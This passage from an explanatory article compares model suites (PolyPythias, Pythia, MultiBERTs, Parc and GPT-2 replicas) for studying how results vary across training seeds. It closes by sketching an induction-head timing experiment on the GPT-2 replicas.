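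Two outliers out of ten also suggest that bad runs may be fairly common at some sizes. If a fifth of GPT-2 medium runs went wrong in this way, a set of five would include at least one bad run about two thirds of the time. The one-fifth rate is very uncertain, because two out of ten is compatible with a true rate from 3% to 56%, and the Pythia recipe differs from CRFM's. But the outliers give some reason to take seriously both the reported fault in medium-a and the low loss scales that worried CRFM. Ten medium runs would make both easier to assess.

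As with the replicas, the seed changed more than the starting weights, so the causes of a difference between two PolyPythia runs can't be separated. The seed also changed the training sequences themselves, not only their order, because the code shuffled whole documents before joining them into sequences.

### Which models suit which questions?

The PolyPythias are usually the better choice for measuring how much a result varies between seeds, because they have twice as many runs per size as the replicas and come in five sizes. Van der Wal and colleagues also published the shuffled datasets, so researchers can look up the text a model had seen by a given step. They can use this to study memorization, or whether a particular document triggered a change in behaviour. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) used the suite to test whether attention heads that help with ambiguous words arise at similar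 points in training and in similar places in the network. It covered nine seeds of the 14M model and all 154 checkpoints of each.

The original Pythia models are best for studying scale, since all ten sizes trained on the same text in the same order. A difference between two sizes could still come from the seed. The PolyPythias can show how large seed differences usually are for sizes up to 410M, but there is no comparable check for larger ones. MultiBERTs have the most runs, so they give the best estimate of the spread between finished models, but they can't be used to study models that generate text from left to right. The Parc models can show whether an early learning pattern depends on the transformer design, because models with the same seed saw the same text at the same step.

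The replicas are the best choice for checking claims about GPT-2 itself. They use the same vocabulary, so prompts written for GPT-2 work unchanged, and they also apply attention before the MLP in each layer, so the MLP's input includes the attention heads' output. Pythia runs attention and the MLP in parallel on the same input and encodes positions differently. A circuit found in GPT-2 small might therefore be missing from every Pythia seed even if GPT-2 training regularly produces it.

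The replicas are also the best of these suites for dating changes between about 2 and 10 billion tokens of training. An experiment on induction heads would need little new code. *Interpretability in the Wild* ran GPT-2 small on 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 tokens, and measured the heads' attention patterns on the repeated text. Because the tokens are random, a model can't use its knowledge of language to predict the repetition. Doing this for all five small replicas at each of the 48 checkpoints between steps 4,800 and 9,500 would require 240 short runs. If the heads formed outside that window in some seeds, the neighbouring checkpoints would show it. The differences between seeds would give the first estimate of how much the timing varies in GPT-2.
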